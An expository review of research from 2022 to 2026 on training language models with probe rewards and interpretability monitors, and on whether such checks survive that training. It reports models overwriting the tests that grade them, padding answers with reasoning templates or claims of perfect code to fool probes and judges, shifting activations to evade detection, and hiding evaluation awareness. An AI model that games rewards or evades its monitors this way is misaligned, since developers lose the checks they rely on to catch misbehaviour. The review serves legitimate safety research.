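The probe was useful as long as it was only used to read the model's intermediate layers. Choosing the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy by 12.1 points. Stopping at the first attempt that scored high enough worked about as well and took an average of 6.3 attempts. When the system answered only the half of the problems with the highest probe scores, 98% of its answers were right. In a model three times as large, the probe's AUROC was 0.97, and choosing the best of 16 attempts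 raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

Probe scores also changed when the model changed its answer. In 490 attempts, the model wrote a correct equation and then replaced it with a wrong one. A similar probe, fitted to the start of each answer, gave the first equation an average score of 0.86 and the second 0.15. This is evidence against the idea that the model still internally represented its first answer as right.

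### The probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's predicted probability of correctness as the reward in two runs of 100 steps. One run started from the model that had already been trained on the verifier and had produced the probe's training data, and the other started from the fine-tuned model. The verifier still scored the answers, but its scores did not affect training.

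| Step | Probe score, verifier-trained start | Verifier score, verifier-trained start | Probe score, fine-tuned start | Verifier score, fine-tuned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the verifier score collapsed after about 30 steps. Anyone watching only the probe would have seen steady progress in both runs. The final 0.99 is the probe's average score, not an AUROC. A well-calibrated probe's average score would have been close to the true share of correct answers.

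That share fell further than the table suggests. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the verifier figures as accuracy, but they appear to be average scores that include the 0.1 given for wrong equations. In a separate evaluation after the second run, 7.7% of the model's answers were correct. If every other answer was a readable equation, the average would be 0.077 + 0.923 × 0.1 = 0.169, close to the 0.166 in their log. Accuracy judged by the first equation in each attempt fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in the first run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the second.

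### The template the model learned

On one problem, the model had to make 62 from 97, 11 and 46. The version trained on the verifier correctly answered 97 − 46 + 11. After the second probe run, the model began with "Let me analyze this step by step" and numbered its steps, but its equation was (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of marker in the reasoning, including numbered steps, "therefore" and phrases such as "this works". The average rose from 2.0 markers per attempt in the verifier-trained model to 4.3 after the second run, and the share of attempts with at least three rose from 15% to 100%. The number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32 in the verifier-trained model, but at only 0.03 after the probe run.

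A correlation of 0.32 is too weak to explain a probe with an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must also have used something more closely related to the arithmetic. But a linear probe adds up its evidence, so enough of one kind can make up for a lack of another. Suppose the score is σ(−2 + 3c + m), where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and m is the number of markers. A correct answer without markers scores σ(1), or about 0.7. A wrong answer with four markers scores σ(2), or about 0.9. If these are the only two answers in the group, their advantages are −0.2 and +0.2, and training makes the wrong answer more likely.

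This explanation fits the second run, but Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test it by adding the phrases to plain wrong answers and measuring the change in the probe's score. The first run also reached 0.99 with a different style, in which the model wrote many answers instead of committing to one early. They suggest, but did not try, fitting the probe to solutions rewritten in a uniform, neutral style, which would remove some of the differences the probe could be detecting instead of correctness.

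### Steering before and after

Before the training runs that used the probe, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no clear effect on accuracy compared with adding a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated this test on the model from the first of those runs. At a medium strength, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random one. They concluded that training had made the direction partly causal.

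The evidence for this is weak. With about 97 partial solutions, the gap of 8.3 points is 1.4 standard errors. Accuracy without steering was 23.7%, so most of the gap came from the random direction making the model worse. At twice the steering strength, the random direction outperformed the probe's direction by 5.2 points.

They also tested a second direction that predicted correctness but was not used in the reward. It did 1.5 points worse than a random direction at the medium strength, which they took as evidence that only the rewarded direction had become causal. But the results for the two directions differ by about 10 points, with a standard error of more than eight.

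The collapse in accuracy is much more certain, because it was large in both runs and measured on thousands of answers. It is unclear how often such a collapse would happen. The whole project cost about $265 in computing, and each starting point was run only once, on one task, with one algorithm and a model of half a billion weights. The KL penalty was only 0.001, and no stronger one was tried.

### Limiting what the probe can reward

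The experiments also included designs in which the probe was only part of the reward. One multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's. The wrong answer with a probe score of 0.9 then earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the plain correct answer earns 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The correct answer now ranks higher, and the advantages become −0.61 for the wrong answer and +0.61 for the correct one.

The product still affects which correct answers the model learns to write, because a correct answer with more markers gets a higher reward than a plain one. It can also reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. A wrong answer can get a reward of up to 0.1, so a correct answer is sure to get more only if its probe score is above 0.1.

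Training on the product did not cause a collapse. When training started from the fine-tuned model, accuracy on the first equation reached 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone. The difference was not significant when only one attempt per problem was counted (p ≈ 0.18).

The limit depends on the verifier's accuracy. If the verifier mistakenly gave the templated answer 1 instead of 0.1, that answer would earn 0.9 again. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a four-billion-weight model against deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scored every answer. Training against one overly lenient verifier lowered the true reward in every replication, and another lowered it by more.

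In the selection design from the first section, the verifier supplied the reward, but the model learned only from the half of its answers with the highest probe scores. Accuracy on the first equation was 59.8%, again not significantly better than with the verifier alone, but the average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as learning to commit early. An average of 0.91 means that at least 9% of attempts contained no answer.

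The cause of this change is unclear. In another part of the project, the training code turned out to have stopped every attempt at its first answer. If the selection run used the same code, the probe was never used to choose between attempts with one answer and attempts with several.

### What a policy gradient leaves out

A further design uses the probe only to reduce noise in the updates. To see why this should be safe, it helps to write out the gradient. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, and R(y) the reward, which may depend on the model's own activations. The average reward is Σ π(y) R(y). By the product rule, its derivative with respect to the weights is

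∇ Σ π(y) R(y) = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇R(y)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals

E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇R(y)]

where E is the average over the model's answers. The second term is the gradient through the probe. Backpropagation could compute it, but policy-gradient methods leave it out. They minimise a loss that *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) writes as

−(1/B) Σ A_i log π(y_i)

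for a batch of B answers. The advantage A_i is a fixed number here, so the probe's score determines how strongly an update favours an answer but contributes no derivative of its own.

This prevents the gradient from directly producing the rescaling shortcut described in the first section. Rescaling doesn't change the probability of any answer, so the derivative of log π along that change is zero for every answer. A plain policy gradient is a weighted sum of these derivatives, so it is zero along that change too. A probe reward should therefore first affect what the model writes. In practice, the effects on text and activations are less cleanly separated, because common optimisers scale each weight's update separately, and any update that changes the text also changes the activations.

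### Using the probe as a baseline

The same algebra allows any number b that doesn't depend on the sampled answer to be subtracted from the reward, because

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

A baseline is the same number subtracted from the reward of every answer. It doesn't change the average update, because the answers' probabilities always add up to 1 and the derivative of their sum is therefore zero. Suppose a correct answer with reward 1 and a wrong one with reward 0 are equally likely, and the derivative of log π with respect to some weight is 0.5 for the correct answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, the update is 0.5 if the model samples the correct answer and 0 if it samples the wrong one, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is 0.25 for either answer, so sampling adds no noise.

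Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using the average probe score of the other answers to the same problem as the baseline. The verifier still provides the only reward, so the model isn't rewarded for raising the probe score. They wrote the code but did not run the experiment.

Leaving out the answer's own score is essential because subtracting it would in effect reward the verifier's score minus the probe's. A correct answer with a probe score of 0.2 would get a reward of 0.8, and one with a probe score of 0.7 would get 0.3, so the model would learn to solve problems in ways that the probe rates as wrong. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), which also takes a baseline from the model's internal states, gives the general condition that the baseline must be independent of the sampled answer given the prompt.

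Meeting this condition leaves the average update unchanged, but *EVPO* (2026) points out that an inaccurate baseline can add more noise than it removes. This design and multiplication both need a verifier to check every answer, so neither helps on tasks with no practical way to check answers, where the probe would be most valuable.

### The reply to the gradient argument

Even without a gradient through the probe, training can produce a model that gets bad answers past it, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but gets past the probe. At 256 answers per step, the model would produce one about every 39 steps. If each update then raised the odds of such an answer by 10%, it would take 97 updates to make it as likely as all the others together. The Countdown runs, which had no gradient through the probe, reached an average score of 0.99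 in 100 steps.

Changes in a model's activations can also affect the score under a policy gradient. Yeung and Ramaswamy computed the score with a frozen copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest version after each round of training, so changes in the activations could affect later rewards. This can't happen in Goodfire's system, which uses the original model as the frozen copy throughout. Yeung and Ramaswamy did not measure how much of the increase came from the text and how much from the activations.

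Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, separated the effect of changed text on probe scores from the effect of changed activations. This ICML 2026 workshop study extended their earlier coding experiment, in which a model could overwrite the tests that graded it, from three runs per condition to ten. To measure the effect of the text alone, they passed the trained model's answers through the original model and applied the probe there. They then compared these scores with the probe's scores for the same text in the trained model, where any difference had to come from changed activations.

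When training penalised answers flagged by the probe, the model first learned to write tampered answers that the probe already missed when applied to the original model. Its activations shifted only after tampering had become common. The gradient argument predicts this order, but the shift was larger than the argument would suggest. By the end of training, the probe's score for the same text had fallen by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was largest at the probe's layer, layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9.

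The penalty on flagged answers seems to have caused the shift in activations. When Wong and colleagues left those answers out of the update instead of penalising them, the model still learned to tamper but its activations did not shift. The study does not establish how the penalty has this effect, but making low-scoring answers more likely may also strengthen whatever internal features those answers share.

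A shift can occur even when the behaviour looks fine. In one run with a very sensitive probe, the model never tampered successfully, but the probe flagged about 60% of its answers at the start and almost none by the end. Its accuracy on the training answers had improved, because all those flags were false alarms. But when Wong and colleagues tested it on tampered answers from other models, it caught 48%, down from 89% at the start. This drop would not have been visible in the training answers or the reward.

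### Accurate monitors that a model can exploit

The probe in the main experiment was trained on general examples of deception, not on tampered code. On a test set from the coding environment, it caught 51% of tampered answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. A large language model judge caught 67% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. In most runs that used either one as a penalty, tampering still became dominant.

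Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy, again made by flipping correct labels at random, did as well or better. Their mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn, whereas a real monitor repeats its mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them during training. For example, 29% of tampered answers in the runs with the judge had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% when there was no monitor. The judge missed such answers slightly more often, but the correlation was only −0.03, so the added explanations account for little of the problem.

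Checking the result with a different judge was of only limited help. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by between 30% and 34% for three other judges that had played no part in training.

A probe trained on tampered answers from three earlier runs was 93.5% accurate, and it suppressed tampering when Wong and colleagues used it as a penalty. The activations did not shift when they repeated those three runs with the penalty. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, the probe's score for the same text fell by an average of 0.32, making it a less reliable measure of tampering.

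Stronger penalties suppressed more tampering but also gave the probe's score more weight in the model's training. With the strongest penalty, which was proportional to that score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. One model answered a programming problem with a function that returned its input. The answer was wrong, but it compiled and the probe scored it only 0.03, so it kept 0.45 of the 0.5 points for working code.

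Easier problems made tampering less likely. Without any monitor, tampering became the dominant behaviour in all ten runs on the standard problems and in 60% of runs on an easier set. Wong and colleagues recommend easier training problems, sensitive monitors and, when the monitor is a probe, dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested this advice in two other environments. In medical conversations, where the reward favoured agreeing with patients, following it lowered the rate of sycophantic answers by 22 percentage points compared with training without a monitor. In short biographies, where the reward favoured detail over truth, it lowered the rate of heavily invented answers by only nine points, while a capable language-model judge lowered the rate by 86. The biography probe had caught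 68% of such answers in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. The paper's conference abstract had said that the improved monitors reduced reward hacking to 0%, but the November version claims only that some of them returned it to pre-training levels.

### Better internal measures in robots

A high internal score can also fail to improve performance when the model's weights never change. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 robotics study, used a sparse autoencoder on Octo, a model that controls a robot arm. Some of the autoencoder's features reflected the task and its stages, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers had Octo generate several short sequences of movements, and a program chose the one with the highest feature score.

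The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed only one of four simulated episodes. Choosing at random also gave one success, while Octo without this selection completed all four. The test is far too small to measure how much the method harms performance. If selecting by score made no difference and five of the eight episodes succeeded, all four of Octo's would be among them one time in 14. The test does show that the features' score was easy to raise and that raising it did not reliably make the robot succeed.

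Menlo's *Why Didn't a Better Encoder Produce a Better Robot Policy?* describes a related failure. The team trained an encoder to turn camera images into a compact code, then froze it while training a robot to imitate demonstrations. They added training on objects and scenes and let the robot's position influence what the encoder extracted. The code eventually did as well as the raw image features on their probing tasks.

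On the cleanest benchmark, the robot succeeded about 90% of the time with ordinary vision, about 85% with an encoder that ignored the robot's position, and 54% with the more sophisticated encoder. It never succeeded when the code replaced vision altogether.

The probing tasks may have measured the wrong information, since knowing which objects are in a scene is not enough to guide a hand. A reply to the post suggests that the part of the network that controls the robot may instead need different training settings, because the new encoder changes the scale and distribution of the code. The reply proposes fitting a linear probe to predict the demonstrator's next action from the code. If this probe does much worse than one fitted to the raw image features, the encoder has probably lost information that the robot needs. If it does equally well, the problem probably lies in how the robot uses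 the code.

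## Whether to train on internal readings or keep them for checking, 2022 to 2026

People were arguing about training on internal readings before most of the experiments with probe rewards were run. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky described the central problem, which is that penalising a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", a line Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026).

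Training against a probe can greatly reduce lying while making the probe much worse at detecting the lies that remain. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 answers, and a probe catches 36 of the lies with no false alarms. If training eliminates the flagged answers and leaves the rest in the same proportions, lies fall from 40% of answers to four in 64, or about 6%. But the probe's detection rate falls from 90% to zero, because only the lies it missed are left.

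In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the argument into a rule against what he called "the Most Forbidden Technique". Under his rule, developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on what their tools reveal about that process. He argued that developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and that training on what the tools reveal produces models whose misbehaviour the tools can no longer detect.

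The rule assumes that developers have few ways to check a model beyond its outputs, that training on a check makes that check less reliable, and that nobody would notice the loss of reliability. In the example above, the probe goes from flagging 36 answers in 100 to flagging none, but it would also flag none if the training had completely succeeded. If developers had many independent checks, they could train on one and use the others to find out what the training had done.

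*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises Matt MacDermott's numerical example of the value of keeping a check out of training. Suppose 90% of the training methods a company might try produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the company discards every model that fails, then out of 100 models it keeps nine of the ten aligned ones and nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so half the models it keeps are aligned. If it instead trains every model to pass, and a model can easily pass without becoming aligned, all 100 pass but only ten are aligned.

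The 10% figure is based on the assumption that training to pass the test never fixes a model. If it fixed more than four-ninths of the misaligned models, training would work better than discarding them, though the company would have no test left to confirm this. Discarding also requires that the company not keep adjusting a failed method until a model passes, because that too optimises against the test, only more slowly.

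### Nanda's reply

Nanda published *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* in February 2026, after people had criticised Goodfire for developing such methods. He argues that all training optimises a proxy. A probe's score is a proxy for good behaviour, but so is a reward model's rating of an answer, which developers routinely train on. By convention, they consider it acceptable to train on a model's behaviour but not on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and few train on its internals. Nanda sees no principle behind this convention. Whether a proxy is safe to train on depends on facts that researchers have not yet established.

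He argues for training on internals because they may let developers specify things that outputs can't. Developers may want to know whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, or only because it recognised it was being tested. Two models that differ in this way can give identical answers throughout training, so no reward based on the answers can favour one over the other.

Nanda also argues that the risk depends on what else the model could learn, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss. The probe has to withstand everything training finds if the model can do well on a task only by defeating it, but if an acceptable solution is available, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. He therefore expects internals to be most useful for influencing how a model generalises when the training data fit both a good lesson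 and a bad one.

He worries more about retraining the probe during training. With a frozen probe, a model may move the information elsewhere in its activations, but a new probe can probably still find it afterwards. If developers refit the probe every 100 steps, the model can evade it only by representing the property in a form that no such probe can read. A commenter objected that each refit repeats the original risk, so a developer who accepts it once should accept it again. But the risk accumulates, and if each round had a 5% chance of making the property unreadable, the chance over ten rounds would be about 40%.

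Nanda conceded that retraining would probably also make the method work better. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) supports half of this trade-off. Its frozen probes failed in the same way as those in the similar experiment in the first section, but harmfulness was still linearly readable from the models' activations, so a new probe could have found it.

### The case for a held-out test set

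Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that it is essential to have a detector that played no part in training. Developers who train on behaviour can still check earlier stages of the causal chain, first the chain of thought and then the activations before it. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no earlier stage to check, and the obvious possibility is that the model now hides the behaviour in its activations. On this view, there is a principled reason to treat internals differently from outputs.

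Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes break, nonlinear probes, probes for other concepts, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. He was not convinced that interpretability already works well enough to serve as a test set, and said there was no lie detector he trusted. In his view, showing that training damages a tool would matter only if the tool was useful or the damage meant that the training had failed.

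Schoen also worried about the burden of proof. He expected companies to adopt any method that seemed to solve reward hacking unless someone had already shown that it caused models to hide their misbehaviour. Nanda thought outside researchers could easily test for this, and called it a high priority. But results from a small open model might not hold for a company's largest one.

### Goodfire's "intentional design"

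Goodfire proposes to use internals at an earlier point, when the training algorithm works out what to change. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives the example of a text that solves maths problems in pirate speech. A model trained on it learns both maths and pirate speech. To see this before it happens, Goodfire decomposes the update with a sparse autoencoder. For feature i it computes

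(1/T) Σ_t a_{i,t} (d_i · g_t)

where T is the number of tokens, a_{i,t} is the feature's activation at token t, d_i is the feature's direction, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations at that token. The result estimates how strongly the text pushes on each feature. A person, or a language model with a list of principles, could then choose to keep the maths and reject the pirate speech.

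Goodfire acknowledges that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails. Training on the data still rewards pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says that other ways of modifying the gradient have worked in its experiments so far, and calls the principle behind them "not fighting backprop".

Critics replied that the choice is limited by the quality of the decomposition. Suppose the autoencoder labels the features for maths and pirate speech but leaves part of the gradient unexplained. If the developer blocks the pirate features while the data continue to reward pirate speech, later updates can increase it through the unexplained part. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer runs, misalignment returned through unpenalised features, which supports this concern. They used a penalty in the loss, so their result does not refute Goodfire's algorithms,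 but those algorithms need to be tested over similarly long runs.

Goodfire suggests preserving a test set by training with one group of tools and testing with another. Tools used during training have to take little compute because they run constantly. A company tests a finished model far less often, so it can use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model at length. Goodfire concedes that both groups may be based on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, which would limit their independence. It also says that all the solutions to this problem are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

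### Keeping the reward away from what the probe reads

Byrnes, whose essay also appeared in February 2026, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He thinks straightforward training on the models' internals is almost certainly a very bad idea. But he thinks human brains do something similar without the obvious failure. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so a reward signal in the brain must respond to the contents of a belief.

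He attributes this to brains storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them in different ways. In a simplified version, a list of numbers b represents what the system expects from a plan, and a score w·b represents how much it wants that plan. The system learns b by predicting what will happen. A probe reads b and contributes to the reward, but the reward changes only w. The reward can therefore make the system want a deceptive plan less without changing how the system represents deception.

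On 13 February, Byrnes corrected his claim that this would create no gradient against the probe. Suppose the system can already form two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. The reward can't create the second plan, but if the system happens to carry it out, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. A plan that only partly evades the probe may also earn some reward, which gives the system a path towards full evasion. Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than its language-model counterpart, but he does not consider it a complete solution.

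The proposal is hard to apply to current language models because they have no known division between weights for beliefs and weights for desires. A commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts each kind of training signal to chosen weights. The commenter also noted that suitable weights may not exist and that creating them could make the model less capable.

Goodfire's frozen copy separates the two more completely, but Byrnes's correction still applies, because the model can learn to write text that misleads the copy. Mowshowitz made this objection in *AI #177 Part 2* (2026), where he called the frozen copy "at least better" but argued that, with enough optimisation, a model would learn to make the copy fool the evaluator. He suspected that Goodfire's experiment had applied too little optimisation pressure to cause a serious problem.

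### Conditions for an exception

By July 2026, supporters of training on internals were mainly arguing for conditional exceptions to the rule against it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* had already proposed an exception with strict conditions. A company would have to evaluate the last version of the model from before any training on internals, and make that version as widely available as the new one. This preserves an uncompromised model to test, but testing it can't reveal problems introduced by the later training.

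Under a looser condition, developers use the probe only in the reward and do not differentiate through it. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment behind this condition in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained models to write short Python functions while showing them the test that would grade the code, so a model could earn full marks by writing the expected answer into the function. They used probes trained to detect deception in general to reduce the reward.

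Some models learned to write answers that evaded the probes. They presented the shortcut as good engineering, filled the answer with irrelevant text, or submitted the shortcut and then admitted it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the models' internal representations also shifted, but no more than in reinforcement learning without a probe.

Other experiments make that last finding look less general. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, the penalty on flagged answers seems to have caused such a shift. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for harmful answers that evaded a probe. About 30% of the evasion remained on identical text, so changed activations caused that part. Keeping the probe out of the gradient reduces the pressure on activations but does not remove it.

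*No, detached linear probes won't save us* (2026) argues that Taufeeque and colleagues' results look good because they trained so briefly. It adds that when the model learns more slowly, it also takes longer to stop lying and can try more ways to evade the probe in the meantime. A commenter on Nanda's essay expected a reward to do more damage than a gradient, because a model that learns to evade one probe through reinforcement learning might evade others as well, while a gradient through one probe may defeat only that probe.

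The penalties must also be strong enough. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment, combining a high KL penalty with a high probe penalty produced honest models in all four cases studied, and these passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat. The KL penalty discourages both the shortcuts and the convoluted excuses for them, because the original model would rarely write either. Cundy and Gleave had also found that a strong KL penalty favoured honesty. But Wong and colleagues' strongest probe penalty made 40% of runs collapse into useless answers, so developers can't just choose the highest setting. They need another measure to check which setting worked.

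The experiments more firmly support Nanda's condition that an acceptable alternative be easy to learn. Gupta and Jenner's models had no honest way to earn the reward, and they learned to evade the probe. Goodfire's model could easily retract a doubtful claim, and the probes remained accurate. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a similar conclusion by Kaufmann and colleagues about the chain of thought. Before training, they classified rewards by whether the part for the reasoning conflicted with the part for the answer. Only conflicting rewards made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. Nanda's condition is difficult to meet on hard tasks, where developers most want help, because honest success is rare.

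### Whether a held-out check stays reliable

Most supporters of such training accept a condition that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, treats as the real red line. Developers must keep some test of what the model is really thinking and not train on it or on "anything remotely similar to it". This condition permits training on some internals, but applying it requires a judgement about what counts as similar.

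Probes appear to have an advantage here over chain-of-thought monitors, because developers can fit new probes to other layers, other data or the finished model. A monitor that reads only the text cannot find reasoning that training has moved into the activations. But withholding a probe from training does not guarantee that it stays accurate. In Taufeeque and colleagues' coding environment, ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward lowered the AUROC of the general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. New probes trained on examples of the shortcut still detected it perfectly. The models had also become more likely to describe such shortcuts as acceptable, which suggests that they no longer represented the shortcuts as deceptive.

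*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* (2026), from the research group Aether, tested what training on one check does to others. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in the same coding environment and used a language-model judge or a probe to penalise suspicious answers. The weaker judge, Claude Haiku 3, began with an AUROC of 0.90, and the stronger one, from DeepSeek, with 0.99. They measured how well each check separated cheating from honest answers with

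d′ = (μ_hack − μ_clean) / σ

where μ_hack and μ_clean are the average suspicion scores for the two kinds of answer, and σ is their typical spread.

The measure d′, which is the gap between the average scores of cheating and honest answers divided by the spread of the scores, distinguishes evading a check from degrading it. Suppose cheating answers average 0.9, honest ones average 0.5 and the spread is 0.2, so d′ is 2. If training lowers the averages to 0.5 and 0.1 without changing the spread, d′ is still 2. A threshold of 0.7 set before training will now miss most of the cheating, but lowering it to 0.3 restores the original performance. If training instead brings the two averages together, no threshold will separate cheating answers from honest ones.

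Training against a probe weakened all the language-model judges, perhaps more than it weakened another probe. Training against the weaker judge weakened the probes, but training against the stronger judge, which the model rarely fooled, improved most of the other checks. The probes read the text through a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations can't explain these effects.

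In one run against the weaker judge, the model wrote hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weaker judge missed the cheating completely. The stronger judge rated everything as more suspicious, including honest code that came with the same claims, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer separate honest answers from cheating at all.

*Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* concludes that a company that trains on one kind of check and tests with the other will often be fine, but can't assume so. The experiment used one model in one environment, and the error bars are wide. The checks lost accuracy gradually, so testing several times during training would be more likely to expose the problem. But if developers keep changing the training in response to the results, they end up optimising against the held-out check.

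These results weaken the simplest position on each side. Whether two tools are "remotely similar", in Kokotajlo's phrase, can't be judged from their type, because a judge that reads text and a probe that reads activations can fail together. Goodfire's proposed division between tools that need few resources and tools that need many would also have to be tested for shared failures. But Mowshowitz's rule doesn't protect the checks either, since ordinary training on outputs can also damage them.

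### What the companies do

The clearest public evidence of how a leading company uses internal readings comes from Anthropic, which has used them for checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of a language model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from it. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers corroborated such findings with other methods, which matters because the tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions.

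The things Nanda would like to be able to train on include whether a model knows it is being tested. If Anthropic trained against an internal reading of this awareness, a later audit that found none would be much weaker evidence that the model was unaware.

In February 2026, Nanda wrote that Anthropic had only very recently started to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. He considered its uses there experimental and did not think the safety case depended on them. He also thought frontier companies were unlikely to train on internals soon, because it would complicate their highly optimised training systems. A commenter estimated that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", but still expected companies to avoid it unless it brought a significant gain.

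The commenter also pointed out that many reward models are nearly probes already, since they apply a linear layer to a network's final activations. But a reward model is usually a separate network, so in that respect it is more like Goodfire's frozen copy than a probe on the model being trained.

Outsiders have little evidence of what companies do in practice. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls for companies to be more open about how they detect and reduce deception, both in training and after release.

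Goodfire is more open about using internal readings for both training and monitoring. In July 2026 it announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, and described using the platform to reproduce RLFR, Goodfire's probe-reward method. In September, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presented probes that detect reward hacking while a model is running. A customer who trained with one set of probes and monitored with the other would need to check that the training had not weakened the monitoring.
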